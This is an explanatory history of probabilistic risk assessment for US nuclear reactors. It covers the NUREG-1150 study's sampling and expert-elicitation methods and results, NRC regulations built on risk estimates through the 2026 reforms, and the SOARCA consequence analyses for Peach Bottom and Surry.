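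The analysts began with event trees and fault trees, as in earlier studies. They then grouped the accident sequences into "plant damage states" according to the plant's condition when the core begins to melt. At Surry, for example, they estimated about 41 core damage accidents per million reactor-years, 28 of which involved a loss of grid power.

The analysts used an accident progression event tree to trace each plant damage state to the failure or survival of the containment. Each tree had about 100 branch points, for questions such as how much zirconium reacts with steam and whether water can cool the debris. The analysts sorted the outcomes into accident progression bins, mainly by when and how the containment failed.

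The detailed source term programs took so long to run that the analysts used them for only perhaps 10 or 20 cases per plant. They fitted simple equations to those results and used them for all other cases. At Peach Bottom this produced 13,895 source terms, which the analysts merged into 54 groups. They ran MACCS once for each group, with local weather and population data. In the main calculation they assumed that 99.5 percent of people within 10 miles would evacuate.

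The average harm per reactor-year is a sum over all the combinations:

R = Σ fᵢ × P(j | i) × P(k | j) × Cₖ.

Here fᵢ is the frequency of plant damage state i, P(j | i) is the chance that state i leads to accident progression bin j, and P(k | j) is the chance that bin j produces a release in source term group k. Cₖ is the average harm that MACCS calculates for group k.

### Latin hypercube sampling

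Many numbers in this sum were uncertain, so the analysts gave the most important ones probability distributions instead of single values. The Reactor Safety Study had used plain Monte Carlo sampling, but a small random sample can miss the rare values that matter most. NUREG-1150 used Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads the sample more evenly. This method divides each input's distribution into as many equally likely intervals as there will be runs, takes one value from each interval, and matches the values of different inputs at random.

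Suppose there are two inputs and four runs. The core damage frequency is equally likely to be 1, 2, 4 or 10 per 100,000 reactor-years, and the chance that the containment fails is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20 or 60 percent. One random matching gives:

| Core damage accidents per 100,000 reactor-years | Chance of containment failure | Containment failures per 100,000 reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
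| 1 | 20% | 0.2 |
| 2 | 60% | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1% | 0.04 |
| 10 | 5% | 0.5 |

Every value appears exactly once. With four plain random draws, there would be a 32 percent chance (0.75⁴) of never drawing the 60 percent.

The matching still affects the estimated mean. These four results average 0.49, but all 16 possible pairs average 0.91, because this sample never combines the highest core damage frequency with a likely containment failure. More runs reduce the error, but the NRC warned that its estimated means could still vary by about a factor of two from sampling alone.

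The analysts varied the weather in MACCS but had no time to vary its other uncertain inputs, such as the cancer risk per unit of dose. The ranges they gave for deaths therefore reflect only uncertainty about accidents and releases. The special committee cited a later study that found the missing uncertainty "could be large".

### The expert panels

For 28 questions on which data were scarce, the project set up seven panels of three to ten experts. It chose people with recognized expertise, shown for example by their publications, from industry, universities, the NRC and its contractors. Some of the questions were:

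- how often the seals on a reactor's coolant pumps would fail, and how large the leak would be;
- whether a hot pipe would burst before the reactor vessel did, relieving the pressure;
- how far the pressure in the containment would rise when the vessel failed;
- at what pressure each containment would break;
- how much radioactive material would escape as molten fuel attacked concrete.

Specialists in decision analysis first trained the experts to express their beliefs as probability distributions. The specialists warned that people tend to be overconfident, and had the experts practice on almanac questions with known answers. The experts then heard presentations on the evidence and had one to four months to study it, run calculations and break each question into smaller parts.

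At a final meeting, the experts explained their methods to one another but did not discuss their estimates, because people in groups tend to conform. Each expert then gave the estimates in private, usually to two interviewers, one trained in the procedure and one who knew the technical subject. The experts later checked the written record of their reasoning.

The analysts averaged the experts' distributions with equal weights. If three experts put the chance of a pipe bursting at 10, 20 and 90 percent, the combined figure is 40 percent. The NRC cited research in which this simple rule had performed best.

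The panels were not fully independent of the project. Ten of the 53 places went to Sandia employees and one went to Joseph Murphy, an NRC official who helped manage the study. Robert Budnitz, a former member of the Lewis committee, also took part. The special committee thought the panels had too many analysts and too few people who had practical engineering experience or had produced the data.

The committee still preferred this procedure to the usual practice, in which analysts make informal judgments and often do not record them. But it found several lapses. For the bursting pipe, only one of three experts had supplied a distribution. The other two had said that the pipe would always fail if it got hot enough for long enough, and the committee could not see how the analysts had turned this into numbers. In another case, the panel had estimated how containments would fail if the pressure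 rose over hours. Sandia's staff extended the estimates to pressure that rises within seconds without consulting the panel again.

### The steel shell at Peach Bottom

The experts disagreed most sharply about whether molten fuel would melt through the steel shell of Peach Bottom's containment. According to the special committee, some thought the shell would almost always fail and others thought it would very rarely fail, and their answers depended little on the conditions of the accident.

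If three of six experts put the chance of failure near 100 percent and three put it near zero, the average is 50 percent, which none of them believes. Replacing one expert with someone from the other camp moves the average to 33 or 67 percent. Accidents in which the shell melted through accounted for about 90 percent of the calculated deaths at Peach Bottom, so the choice of panel members strongly affected the plant's estimated risk. The full distribution shows the disagreement as two separate peaks, but quoting only the mean loses it. The committee called for a better answer to whether the shell would melt through.

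### Results

The table gives the study's core damage frequencies as accidents per million reactor-years. Internal events are equipment failures, human errors and losses of grid power during full-power operation. The earthquake column gives two means. The first uses Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's estimates of ground shaking, and the second uses the Electric Power Research Institute's.

| Plant | Internal events: mean (5th to 95th percentile) | Fire: mean | Earthquakes: mean | Chance that the containment fails early or is bypassed, given core damage from internal events |
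|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surry | 40 (6.8 to 130) | 11 | 120 or 25 | 13% |
| Peach Bottom | 4.5 (0.35 to 13) | 20 | 77 or 3.1 | 57% |
| Sequoyah | 57 (12 to 180) | not studied | not studied | 13% |
| Grand Gulf | 4.0 (0.17 to 12) | not studied | not studied | about 50% |
| Zion | 340 (110 to 840) | not studied | not studied | 2% |

The two boiling water reactors had much lower core damage frequencies from internal events but much weaker containments. Accidents involving leaking coolant pump seals contributed 85 percent of Zion's high core damage frequency. Sandia's reviewers had found this kind of accident missing from the owner's 1981 study. The owner promised a more reliable water supply, better seals and new procedures, which would cut the total to about 50 per million.

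The two earthquake estimates differ by a factor of about five at Surry and 25 at Peach Bottom. Livermore had asked five experts to weight eight models of how shaking weakens with distance. Four experts gave one model no weight, while the fifth, who had devised it, gave it all of his. That model therefore received 20 percent of the total weight, and the special committee considered this the main reason Livermore's figures were higher. The two sets of estimates agreed much better on medians than on means. For example, if four experts estimate 1 and the fifth estimates 50, the median is 1 but the mean is almost 11. The NRC considered the two sets equally valid.

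The health objectives limit the annual risk of early death within a mile of the plant to about five in 10 million, and the annual risk of fatal cancer within 10 miles to two in a million. The average risks from internal events at all five plants, and from fires at Surry and Peach Bottom, were well below both limits.

A rough calculation for Surry supports the result for early deaths. Early containment failure or bypass would happen about five times in a million reactor-years (40 × 0.13), which is ten times the limit for early deaths. Surry therefore meets the objective if such an accident has less than a one in ten chance of killing a given neighbor. That is plausible, since a plume covers only some directions and the analysts assumed that nearly everyone would evacuate.

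But the comparison leaves out earthquakes, which by Livermore's figures were the largest cause of core damage at both plants where analysts studied them. The NRC did not publish the resulting risk to the public in its main report. It reasoned that an earthquake strong enough to wreck a reactor would also destroy houses and dams, and it wanted to compare those losses with the harm from the reactor first. That comparison is reasonable, but leaving the figures out made the total risk look smaller.

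### Surry and Peach Bottom compared with 1975

The Reactor Safety Study gave medians for internal events, so the special committee compared those. The median core damage frequency fell from 60 to 23 per million reactor-years at Surry, a factor of 2.6, and from 29 to 1.9 at Peach Bottom, a factor of 15.

Changes to the plant explain the drop at Surry. Its owner had connected the emergency water systems of the two units so that each could back up the other. This more than offset the newly recognized danger of leaking pump seals, which had raised the estimated frequency of small leaks tenfold. At Peach Bottom, the owner had dealt with the two failures that dominated the 1975 figure by improving the shutdown equipment and making it possible to vent the containment if the decay heat removal systems failed. Better calculations also showed that a reactor that failed to shut down would produce less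 power than analysts had thought, which gave operators more time. The committee did not separate the effect of these calculations from that of the new equipment.

The NRC wrote that newer methods had removed some pessimistic assumptions and revealed new ways for operators to recover, but had also revealed new kinds of failure.

Better models mattered more for the release estimates. In 1975 the analysts assumed that every melted core would breach the containment, if only through the floor. In NUREG-1150, Surry's containment stays intact in about four out of five core damage accidents, partly because new data and calculations had raised its estimated failure pressure from 80 to 130 pounds per square inch. The later analysts also expected more iodine to stay in water as cesium iodide. Given core damage, the median chance of releasing at least a tenth of the iodine or cesium fell at least fivefold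 at both plants. Combined with the 2.6-fold drop in core damage frequency at Surry, this made such releases at least 13 times less likely there, with most of the reduction coming from better models. At Peach Bottom the drop in core damage frequency contributed more.

The estimated risk to the public was also lower than in the Reactor Safety Study. For Surry, NUREG-1150 estimated an average of about two early deaths per million reactor-years from internal events, and one fatal cancer in about 200 reactor-years. The Reactor Safety Study's averages for 100 reactors work out to 30 early deaths per million reactor-years and one fatal cancer in about 50 reactor-years. These figures are less comparable because the 1975 averages cover many sites and both types of reactor.

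Wider uncertainty explains little of the change in medians, but it affects comparisons of means, because a few high estimates pull a mean upward. Surry's new mean for internal events is 40, only a third below the 1975 median for internal events. Including fires and earthquakes raises the mean to 76 or 171, depending on the earthquake estimates, and both totals are higher than that 1975 median.

### The special committee's verdict and the staff's replies

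The special committee called NUREG-1150 a substantial step forward and recommended publishing it as soon as possible. The committee's clearest example of a remaining weakness was the study's treatment of human error. If a boiling water reactor fails to shut down, operators have only a few minutes to inject a neutron-absorbing liquid. A Brookhaven team estimated a 2 percent chance that operators at Peach Bottom would fail to start the injection. A Sandia team, using another method, estimated a 0.01 percent chance for Grand Gulf, 200 times lower. Yet the operators at Grand Gulf had to fetch keys first, and the analysts assumed that only two people would be in the control room, compared with three at Peach Bottom. The committee found nothing in the records of the two control rooms that explained the difference.

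The analysts also left out most cases in which operators misread the situation and take a harmful action, as happened at Three Mile Island. The committee thought such errors might add as much risk as some of the equipment failures in the study. It doubted that anyone could put a number on the quality of a plant's management, although most experts blamed poor management in part for the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.

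The NRC published the final summary in December 1990. The third volume followed in January 1991 and contains the staff's replies to comments on both drafts. The staff accepted the advice to publish without major new work, so it made modest changes and did almost no further technical analysis. It planned to add the promised improvements at Zion and rewrite the chapters on the study's general lessons. Because events outside the study could easily outweigh very low estimates, the staff also put warnings about such estimates on its charts. It agreed with the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards that only people who thoroughly understood the study's limitations should use its results.

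### The Lewis committee's objections

With NUREG-1150, the NRC answered some of the criticisms the Lewis committee had made in 1978. It published two drafts, submitted both to outside review, and revised the study extensively after the first. The analysts recorded where they had used expert judgment and whose judgment it was. The NRC also warned that the five plants it studied did not represent all other plants.

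The analysts replaced the geometric mean with a modified version of the beta factor to estimate common-cause failures. The beta factor is the share of a component's failures that also disable an identical component. If a pump fails once in 100 demands and beta is 0.1, both pumps fail together once in 1,000. The geometric mean gave the same answer in this example, but analysts can estimate beta from operating records, though these were still sparse for rare failures. The special committee wanted better support for the estimated chance that all of a plant's batteries would fail at once, an estimate critical to the results. It also noted that the analysts had not considered common-cause failures in control circuits.

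The Lewis committee had been certain that the Reactor Safety Study's error bands were too narrow, but NUREG-1150 changed them less than its elaborate method might suggest. At Surry, the upper bound for core damage was 5.8 times the median in 1975 and 5.6 times in 1990. At Peach Bottom, the ratio rose from 4.5 to 6.8. NUREG-1150 treated uncertainty about melting fuel and releases much more thoroughly than the earlier study, but it did not include the uncertainty about cancer risk that the Lewis committee had asked for.

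NUREG-1150 also could not show that its list of accidents was complete. It left out sabotage, as the Reactor Safety Study had in 1975, and every accident that starts while a reactor is shut down or running at low power. The NRC began studying low-power and shutdown accidents at Surry and Grand Gulf in fiscal year 1989, before it published the final version of NUREG-1150.

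## How risk estimates entered NRC regulation, 1979 to 2026

The NRC was already using risk estimates to make rules while the laboratories were recalculating them. Its 1979 policy statement had allowed the staff to use risk assessment to rank accidents. The agency later also used risk estimates to decide whether a safety improvement was worth its cost and whether the remaining risk was acceptable. An error that affects every accident equally does not change their ranking. It can still distort the other two decisions, because a cost comparison depends on how much an improvement reduces the risk, and a judgment of acceptability depends on the total risk, including accidents nobody has thought of.

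### Failed shutdowns and station blackouts

The dispute that Epler began in 1969 over reactors failing to shut down took 15 years to produce a rule. According to a staff paper to the commissioners, a 1980 review found that such accidents might be unacceptably frequent, and the staff recommended a rule that September. Actual failures strengthened the case. The Union of Concerned Scientists counts three at Browns Ferry in June 1980 and two at Salem in February 1983. At Browns Ferry, about 40 percent of one reactor's control rods did not go in fully. At Salem, circuit breakers stuck and operators had to shut the reactor down by hand.

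The 1984 rule required backup equipment independent of the normal shutdown system. The staff chose the equipment by comparing its cost with the estimated reduction in risk. The NRC's *Regulatory Effectiveness of the Anticipated Transient Without Scram Rule* later found that the rule had reduced the risk.

The station blackout rule followed in 1988. The staff's report that June explained the reasons for concern, including how often plants lost grid power and how often their emergency diesel generators failed. The rule required each plant to show that it could keep the core cool without alternating current for a set time, usually four or eight hours, which is much shorter than the 2011 outage at Fukushima.

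The staff expected the rule to prevent a total dose of 145,000 person-rem, or 1,450 person-sieverts, for about $60 million. At 0.05 cancer deaths per sievert, that is about 73 deaths. The cost was about $400 per person-rem, well below the $1,000 the NRC then used as a benchmark. But the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards reports that carrying out the rule cost four times the estimate, which would raise the figure to about $1,650. The committee still thought the rule appeared cost-effective. The staff noted in NRC (1997) that such calculations overstated the cost per person-rem because they only partly counted the rule's other benefits.

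Raughley, of the NRC's research office, compared the rule's results with what the agency had expected. According to the committee, the average reduction in core damage frequency was consistent with the objective of 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year. Because that reduction is calculated, the condition of the diesel generators is better evidence. Before the rule, only 11 of 78 reactors had formal programs to keep their generators reliable, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Dark and Dangerous*. A later study of all 103 operating plants found lower blackout risks than earlier estimates, partly because the generators were performing better.

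### The safety goals

In August 1986 the NRC adopted a policy on how safe nuclear plants should be. Under its two quantitative health objectives, a plant should add no more than 0.1 percent to the risks its neighbors already face.

In the early 1980s, about five in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year. One-thousandth of that rate is 5 × 10⁻⁷, so the average person living within a mile of a plant should face no more than a one in 2 million annual chance of early death from a reactor accident. About two in 1,000 Americans died of cancer each year, which gives an annual limit of 2 × 10⁻⁶, or one in 500,000, for fatal cancer among people living within 10 miles of a plant.

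Checking a plant against these limits takes a Level 3 analysis, which few plants had. The NRC therefore adopted two simpler benchmarks, a core damage frequency of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year and a large early release frequency of 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year. A large early release is one big enough and soon enough to kill people before they can evacuate. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) explains their derivation. A plant at the second benchmark meets the objective for early deaths if such a release has less than a one in 20 chance of killing a given neighbor, since 10⁻⁵ × 0.05 = 5 × 10⁻⁷.

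The objectives limit the risk to the average individual near a plant. They do not limit total deaths or how much land an accident may contaminate, so they are the same near New York City as in sparsely populated areas. The NRC called them goals rather than requirements, and intended its staff to use them to judge its rules in general, not to license individual plants.

### Every plant examines itself

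In November 1988 the NRC asked every reactor owner to look for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident. Owners could choose their method, and all chose probabilistic risk assessment. They found several hundred possible improvements, many of them inexpensive changes to equipment and procedures.

By the mid-1990s, nearly every US plant had its own risk model. In a 1995 policy statement, the NRC said it would use risk assessment in all regulatory matters as far as the methods and data allowed. The assessments were to complement traditional engineering rules and defense in depth.

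### Regulatory Guide 1.174

Plant owners wanted to use their risk models to relax requirements they considered excessive, such as how often they had to test a valve. In 1998 the NRC published Regulatory Guide 1.174, which set out how much added risk it would accept from such changes. In 2000 it began using the same risk scale to grade inspection findings by color. A worse color leads to more inspections and closer scrutiny from senior officials.

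| Increase in core damage frequency per reactor-year | Proposed change under Guide 1.174 | Inspection finding |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10⁻⁶ | Very small; normally acceptable | Green |
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | Small; acceptable if the plant's total is below 10⁻⁴ | White |
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | Normally not acceptable | Yellow |
| Above 10⁻⁴ | Normally not acceptable | Red |

For large early releases, the limits are ten times lower.

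Suppose an owner wants more time to repair an emergency pump while the reactor runs. The plant's core damage frequency is 4 × 10⁻⁵. With the longer repair time, the pump would be out of service for 3 percent of the year instead of 1 percent. While it is out, the core damage frequency is higher by 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year. The average increase is

0.02 × 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ = 3 × 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year.

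The new total is 4.3 × 10⁻⁵, below 10⁻⁴, and the change falls in the middle region, so the NRC could approve it if the increase in large early releases is also acceptable. At Zion, where NUREG-1150 put the core damage frequency at 3.4 × 10⁻⁴, the NRC would normally reject the same change.

The owner must also show that the change preserves defense in depth and safety margins, and must monitor its effects. These conditions matter because the change would fall in the unacceptable region if the true increase in risk were a little over three times the calculated one. For comparison, NUREG-1150's 90 percent range for Surry's core damage frequency spanned a factor of 19. Some errors cancel when analysts subtract one estimate from another, but the difference still leaves out any effect the change has on accidents missing from the model.

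### The case against the plant studies

In his 2000 report for the Union of Concerned Scientists, Lochbaum argued that the plant studies were too poor to justify relaxing any rule. He wrote that they assumed plants met every requirement, had no design errors and did not age, that reactor vessels never failed, and that workers made few serious mistakes. They also left out accidents outside the reactor, such as those in used fuel pools.

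His evidence on design was strong. Owners reported 3,540 design errors between 1985 and 1994, almost one a day. When he raised the subject at a meeting in January 1999, the NRC's research director, Ashok Thadani, agreed that leaving design errors out of the models was "a recognized weakness". Thadani defended the omission by arguing that a design error is a blunder, not a random event, and doesn't suit a probabilistic treatment because a plant either has one or does not. But the omission means that the calculated frequencies apply only to plants built as their designers intended.

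On human error, Lochbaum cited an Idaho laboratory's review of 20 mishaps in which people's actions accounted on average for over 90 percent of the added risk, compared with 5 to 8 percent of the risk in the plant studies. The comparison is suggestive but not quite fair, because mishaps are not a random sample of plant operation.

He also compared plants that should have had similar results. Callaway in Missouri and Wolf Creek in Kansas were built from the same blueprints. At Callaway, the most likely cause of core damage was a broken pipe flooding a room full of electrical equipment. Wolf Creek's analysts estimated that the same flood in the same room was one-tenth as likely to damage the core. The Tennessee Valley Authority first estimated that its new Watts Bar plant would damage its core once in 3,030 years, about nine times as often as its sister plant Sequoyah. It then recalculated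 the figure as once in 12,500 years. The NRC had set no standard for the studies, and owners did not define core damage the same way.

The early-death objective in the NRC's safety goals limits the risk to individuals within a mile of a plant. If 1,000 people lived that close to each of 100 reactors, the objective would allow 0.05 early deaths a year among them. Lochbaum instead took one-tenth of one percent of the country's 95,644 accidental deaths in 1997 and wrongly concluded that the NRC would tolerate about 95 deaths a year from reactors.

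The industry and the NRC responded to the lack of standards. Reactor owners had begun to review one another's models, and in 2002 engineering societies published a standard for risk assessments, which the NRC endorsed with conditions. More broadly, the NRC replied that it used risk estimates only to supplement its engineering rules. But its staff had conceded in 1998 that it might be very hard to show that risk-informed changes would substantially improve safety.

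### Davis-Besse

The NRC soon used Guide 1.174 in a decision that went badly. In 2001 several plants found cracks in the tubes that carry the control rod drives through the top of the reactor vessel. If a tube broke off, the reactor would lose coolant. The NRC asked the most susceptible plants to inspect their tubes by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse in Ohio, wanted to wait until it refueled at the end of March 2002. The NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down, but then let it run until 16 February, partly because of a risk estimate.

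When workers inspected the tubes, they found that boric acid leaking from the reactor had eaten a cavity the size of a football through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining, less than half an inch thick, was holding back the reactor's pressure. The estimate had covered broken tubes but not a corroded vessel head. In 2004 the General Accounting Office concluded that the estimate was flawed and too low but still exceeded the level of risk the NRC normally accepted.

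The NRC's inspector general found that the cost of a shutdown to FirstEnergy had influenced the staff. The agency's chairman, Richard Meserve, denied that the staff had put money before safety. The NRC also told the accounting office that it did not need new guidance for deciding when to shut down a plant. FirstEnergy's own investigation blamed managers who had focused on production and done the minimum to satisfy regulators.

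If the lining had burst, emergency cooling should have replaced the lost water. But engineers later found that debris could have blocked the water supply to the emergency pumps and damaged some of the pumps. Thadani had said the models did not cover design faults of this kind. The NRC eventually put the chance of core damage during the year before the shutdown at about six in 1,000, or 60 times its benchmark for a reactor-year, and graded the finding red.

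### Which uses the studies supported

The studies have been most successful at ranking weaknesses. Analysts drew attention to small leaks before Three Mile Island, to blackouts before the 1988 rule and to pump seals at Zion, and engineers could then examine the equipment and fix it. Engineers cannot check in the same way a finding that something is unimportant. Callaway and Wolf Creek show that such a finding may depend on who did the analysis, and Davis-Besse shows that the model may omit the problem. The studies are therefore better grounds for adding a requirement than for removing one.

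The risk estimates gave moderate support for weighing costs against benefits. The blackout rule appeared well worth its cost beforehand, but the fourfold overrun would put its cost about 65 percent above the benchmark, so the case for the rule came to depend partly on benefits that the staff had not fully counted. The estimates gave the least support for judging whether the total risk is acceptable, because that judgment depends on how complete the list of accidents is.

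### Part 53 and Executive Order 14300

The NRC has since given risk figures a larger role. In March 2026 it published *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors*, known as Part 53, which took effect on 29 April. The rule offers a way to license any type of reactor, including those not cooled by water. It came more than a year before the deadline set by Congress, according to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026).

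During drafting, the staff considered writing the 1986 health objectives into the rule. Stein (2022), in *Quantitative Health Objectives in a Performance-based Regulation*, objected to using them to assess a plant's performance. An inspector cannot observe a one in 2 million chance of death the way they can test a pump. The commissioners later had the objectives removed. The NRC's final text instead requires "comprehensive risk metrics" that meet objectives acceptable to the agency, and gives no number. According to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), the commissioners had also said that applicants could evaluate risk with a PRA or other methods, including qualitative ones.

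Part 53 thus makes a judgment of total risk part of licensing for designs with little or no operating experience. The earlier studies supported this use of risk estimates less than any other. Applicants must still provide defense in depth. Some new designs also hold much less radioactive material than a large reactor, which limits the harm an overlooked accident could do.

President Trump's Executive Order 14300 of May 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), also affects existing plants. It accused the NRC of trying to protect Americans from "the most remote risks" without regard to the cost. It told the agency to revise all its regulations within 18 months, focus safety assessments on "credible, realistic risks" and reconsider the linear no-threshold model. Reconsidering that model could change the results of risk studies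 without any change to a plant, because many of the estimated cancer deaths would disappear if analysts assumed that small doses of radiation were harmless.

Under the order, the NRC proposed a rule in 2026 called *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. It would sort the events a new plant must withstand by how often they are likely to start. The frequency thresholds would put a number on the old idea of a "credible" accident, and the agency calls them "data-backed". US reactors have run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years, so if an event has never happened, that record alone shows with 95 percent confidence only that it occurs less than about once in 1,700 reactor-years. Any lower estimate has to be supported by other data or by calculation.

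The same proposal would let owners use risk estimates to decide whether a change to a plant needs NRC approval, which the commissioners declined to allow in 1999. The owner would have to use a model that the NRC had already accepted and preserve defense in depth and safety margins. The agency says it is not trying to relicense plants "on a probabilistic basis". But the NRC reviews the owner's estimate before a change under Guide 1.174, and the proposal could remove that review if the estimate is low enough. At Indian Point in the 1980s, outside reviewers learned that the owners had postponed a repair that the owners' study had counted as done.

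In July 2026 the NRC proposed replacing its requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" with fixed thresholds. A letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) in September counted 27 rulemakings under the order and questioned whether the agency had evaluated their combined effect on safety. The following month the NRC finalized a rule that lets applicants reuse evidence from reactors that the Energy or War Department has already authorized. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) calls it the first major change to the NRC's reactor regulations under the order.

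In November the agency also narrowed the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, whose members and consultants had raised concerns about the China syndrome and the failure to scram in the 1960s. The committee will concentrate on safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supported the change.

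## SOARCA and the disputes over it, 2007 to 2022

The NRC began the State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses (SOARCA) in 2007, when critics were still quoting casualty figures from Sandia's 1982 study. The NRC and Sandia modeled a few severe accidents at Peach Bottom and Surry, the two plants in the Reactor Safety Study, and published the results in 2012. SOARCA found later and smaller radioactive releases than those in the 1982 study, and almost no chance of early deaths. The disputes were mainly about how much credit SOARCA gave to emergency equipment and how it reported cancer deaths.

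### Why the NRC wanted new figures

After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, the NRC reanalyzed the accidents that an attack on a plant might cause. According to the NRC's *State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses (SOARCA) Report* (2012), also known as NUREG-1935, this work confirmed that some older studies were too pessimistic to be useful. Since those studies, operators had also gained better procedures and training, but many reactors now ran at higher power and kept their fuel longer, which changes the amount of radioactive material in the core.

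SOARCA's stated aims included updating the 1982 estimates and helping the NRC explain severe accidents to the public. The agency wrote a brochure for general readers, *Modeling Potential Reactor Accident Consequences*, which describes the predictions of earlier studies as out of date. It also appointed eleven outside reviewers. Canavan, Clement and colleagues (2010) wrote in the draft of their report, *Peer Review of the State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analysis (SOARCA) Project*, that an anticipated result was "a major change in the general public's perceptions of nuclear reactor safety". That expectation is a reason to look closely at the choices that made the figures smaller, although it does not make the results wrong.

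### Selected accidents instead of a full risk assessment

The SOARCA team chose a few accidents and modeled them in more detail, instead of adding up the risk from every accident sequence it could find, as in a full PRA. Ideally it would have chosen the accidents that a Level 3 assessment had shown to matter most, but no current Level 3 study covering both internal and external events was generally available, so the team used core damage frequency as a substitute for risk. It kept groups of similar sequences with a combined frequency of at least 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year, or 10⁻⁷ if the accident would bypass the containment or break it early.

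Grouping the sequences made the cutoff less arbitrary. Ten similar sequences with a frequency of 2 × 10⁻⁷ each would fall below the 10⁻⁶ cutoff individually, but as a group they total 2 × 10⁻⁶ and exceed it. But before grouping, the team discarded individual sequences from internal events with frequencies below 10⁻⁸, which removed 4 percent of the internal-event core damage frequency at Peach Bottom and 7 percent at Surry.

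Most of the remaining accidents were station blackouts, which the team modeled as caused by an earthquake. In a long-term blackout, the plant loses all alternating current but still has its batteries. In a short-term blackout, a stronger earthquake also disables the batteries or empties a vital water tank, so the core melts sooner. At Surry, the team added a version of the short-term blackout in which hot gas bursts a steam generator tube and lets radioactivity bypass the containment.

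SOARCA also included the two-valve failure that the Reactor Safety Study had found at Surry. The 1975 team had estimated its frequency at four in a million per reactor-year, but the new estimate was three in 100 million, below the cutoff. The SOARCA team had selected this accident partly because it believed the owner's estimate was much higher. In 2011 the staff learned that the higher figure described a smaller leak, but they kept the accident because it had been considered important in earlier studies. The short-term blackout at Peach Bottom was also below the cutoff, and the team kept it for a similar reason.

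SOARCA left out accidents at more than one reactor, accidents during shutdown, fires in used fuel pools, and sabotage. It also excluded earthquakes strong enough to break the containment and damage the core at the same time. The NRC argued that nobody could estimate the size of the resulting hole in the containment well enough, and that such an earthquake would do great harm even without a reactor. But in the owners' study of Indian Point, earthquakes were the main cause of two of the three kinds of release that could lead to early deaths at Unit 2. SOARCA's finding that no accident caused a large early release therefore applies only to the accidents it modeled.

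Ken Canavan of the Electric Power Research Institute, who reviewed the choice of accidents, thought the study had met its goals. But he warned that several less likely accidents, taken together, could add to the risk and might do more harm than the ones SOARCA evaluated. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had urged the staff in 2008 to carry out full Level 3 assessments of the pilot plants before extending the method to other plants.

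### From the reactor to the public

Sandia's meltdown code, MELCOR, divides the reactor and its buildings into connected compartments. At each time step, it calculates how water, steam and heat move between them, how the fuel melts, how much hydrogen forms, and where the radioactive material goes. In the 1980s, analysts passed results from one specialized program to the next, a method that did not always capture how one process affected another.

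Analysts had long expected that a steam generator tube bursting during an accident at Surry would cause a large early release. In the MELCOR calculation, the hot gas that bursts the tube soon breaks a larger pipe inside the containment building, and most of the radioactivity then escapes into the building instead of through the tube.

In the long-term blackout at Peach Bottom, a pump driven by the reactor's steam keeps the core covered at first. After four hours the batteries run out and the operators can no longer read the water level. The pump keeps running at a constant rate, overfills the reactor and floods its own turbine about an hour later. The remaining water boils away, and core damage begins nine hours after the earthquake. At 20 hours molten fuel breaks through the reactor vessel, and about 15 minutes later it melts through the steel shell of the containment. The experts consulted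 for NUREG-1150 had disagreed sharply about whether molten fuel would melt through the shell. According to later research, water on the floor would almost certainly prevent this, but in this scenario no water is available.

The team then used MACCS to calculate the harm to people, using about 1,000 weather samples for each site. It split each release into segments, usually an hour long. Each segment traveled in a straight line, but its direction could differ from the previous one's as the wind changed. The team assumed that 99.5 percent of people within 10 miles would evacuate, along with 20 percent of those between 10 and 20 miles away who had not been told to leave. It also assumed that nobody would eat contaminated food, since other supplies would be available.

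### Results without the added equipment

The team analyzed each accident twice. In the "mitigated" case, operators successfully used portable pumps, generators and procedures that the NRC had required after the 2001 attacks. The table gives the results for the "unmitigated" case, in which they did not. The last column uses the linear no-threshold model and assumes the accident has happened.

| Accident | Frequency per reactor-year | Core damage begins | Release begins | Expected cancer deaths per 100,000 people within 10 miles |
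|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peach Bottom, long-term blackout | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 9 hours | 20 hours | 9 |
| Peach Bottom, short-term blackout, steam-driven pump started by hand | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 7 hours | 17 hours | 7 |
| Peach Bottom, short-term blackout, pump not started | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 hour | 8 hours | 20 |
| Surry, long-term blackout | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 16 hours | 45 hours | 5 |
| Surry, short-term blackout | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 hours | 25 hours | 9 |
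| Surry, short-term blackout with burst tube | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 hours | 3.5 hours | 30 |
| Surry, two-valve failure | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 13 hours | 13 hours | 30 |

SST1, the worst standard release in the 1982 study, began after an hour and a half and let out 45 percent of the core's iodine and 67 percent of its cesium. Most of the SOARCA accidents released 2 percent or less of each. The exceptions were the worst short-term blackout at Peach Bottom, which released 12 percent of the iodine, and the two-valve failure at Surry, which released 16 percent. Both released only about 2 percent of the cesium, the main source of long-term contamination.

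The 1982 study had calculated averages of 92 early deaths at Peach Bottom and 45 at Surry for SST1. SOARCA calculated none, except from a two-valve accident at Surry, which gave someone living very close to the plant a chance of early death of about 10⁻¹⁴ per reactor-year. The average for the other accidents was zero, so they caused no early deaths in any of the weather the team sampled. For those accidents, SOARCA therefore also challenged the 1982 peaks that had alarmed the public.

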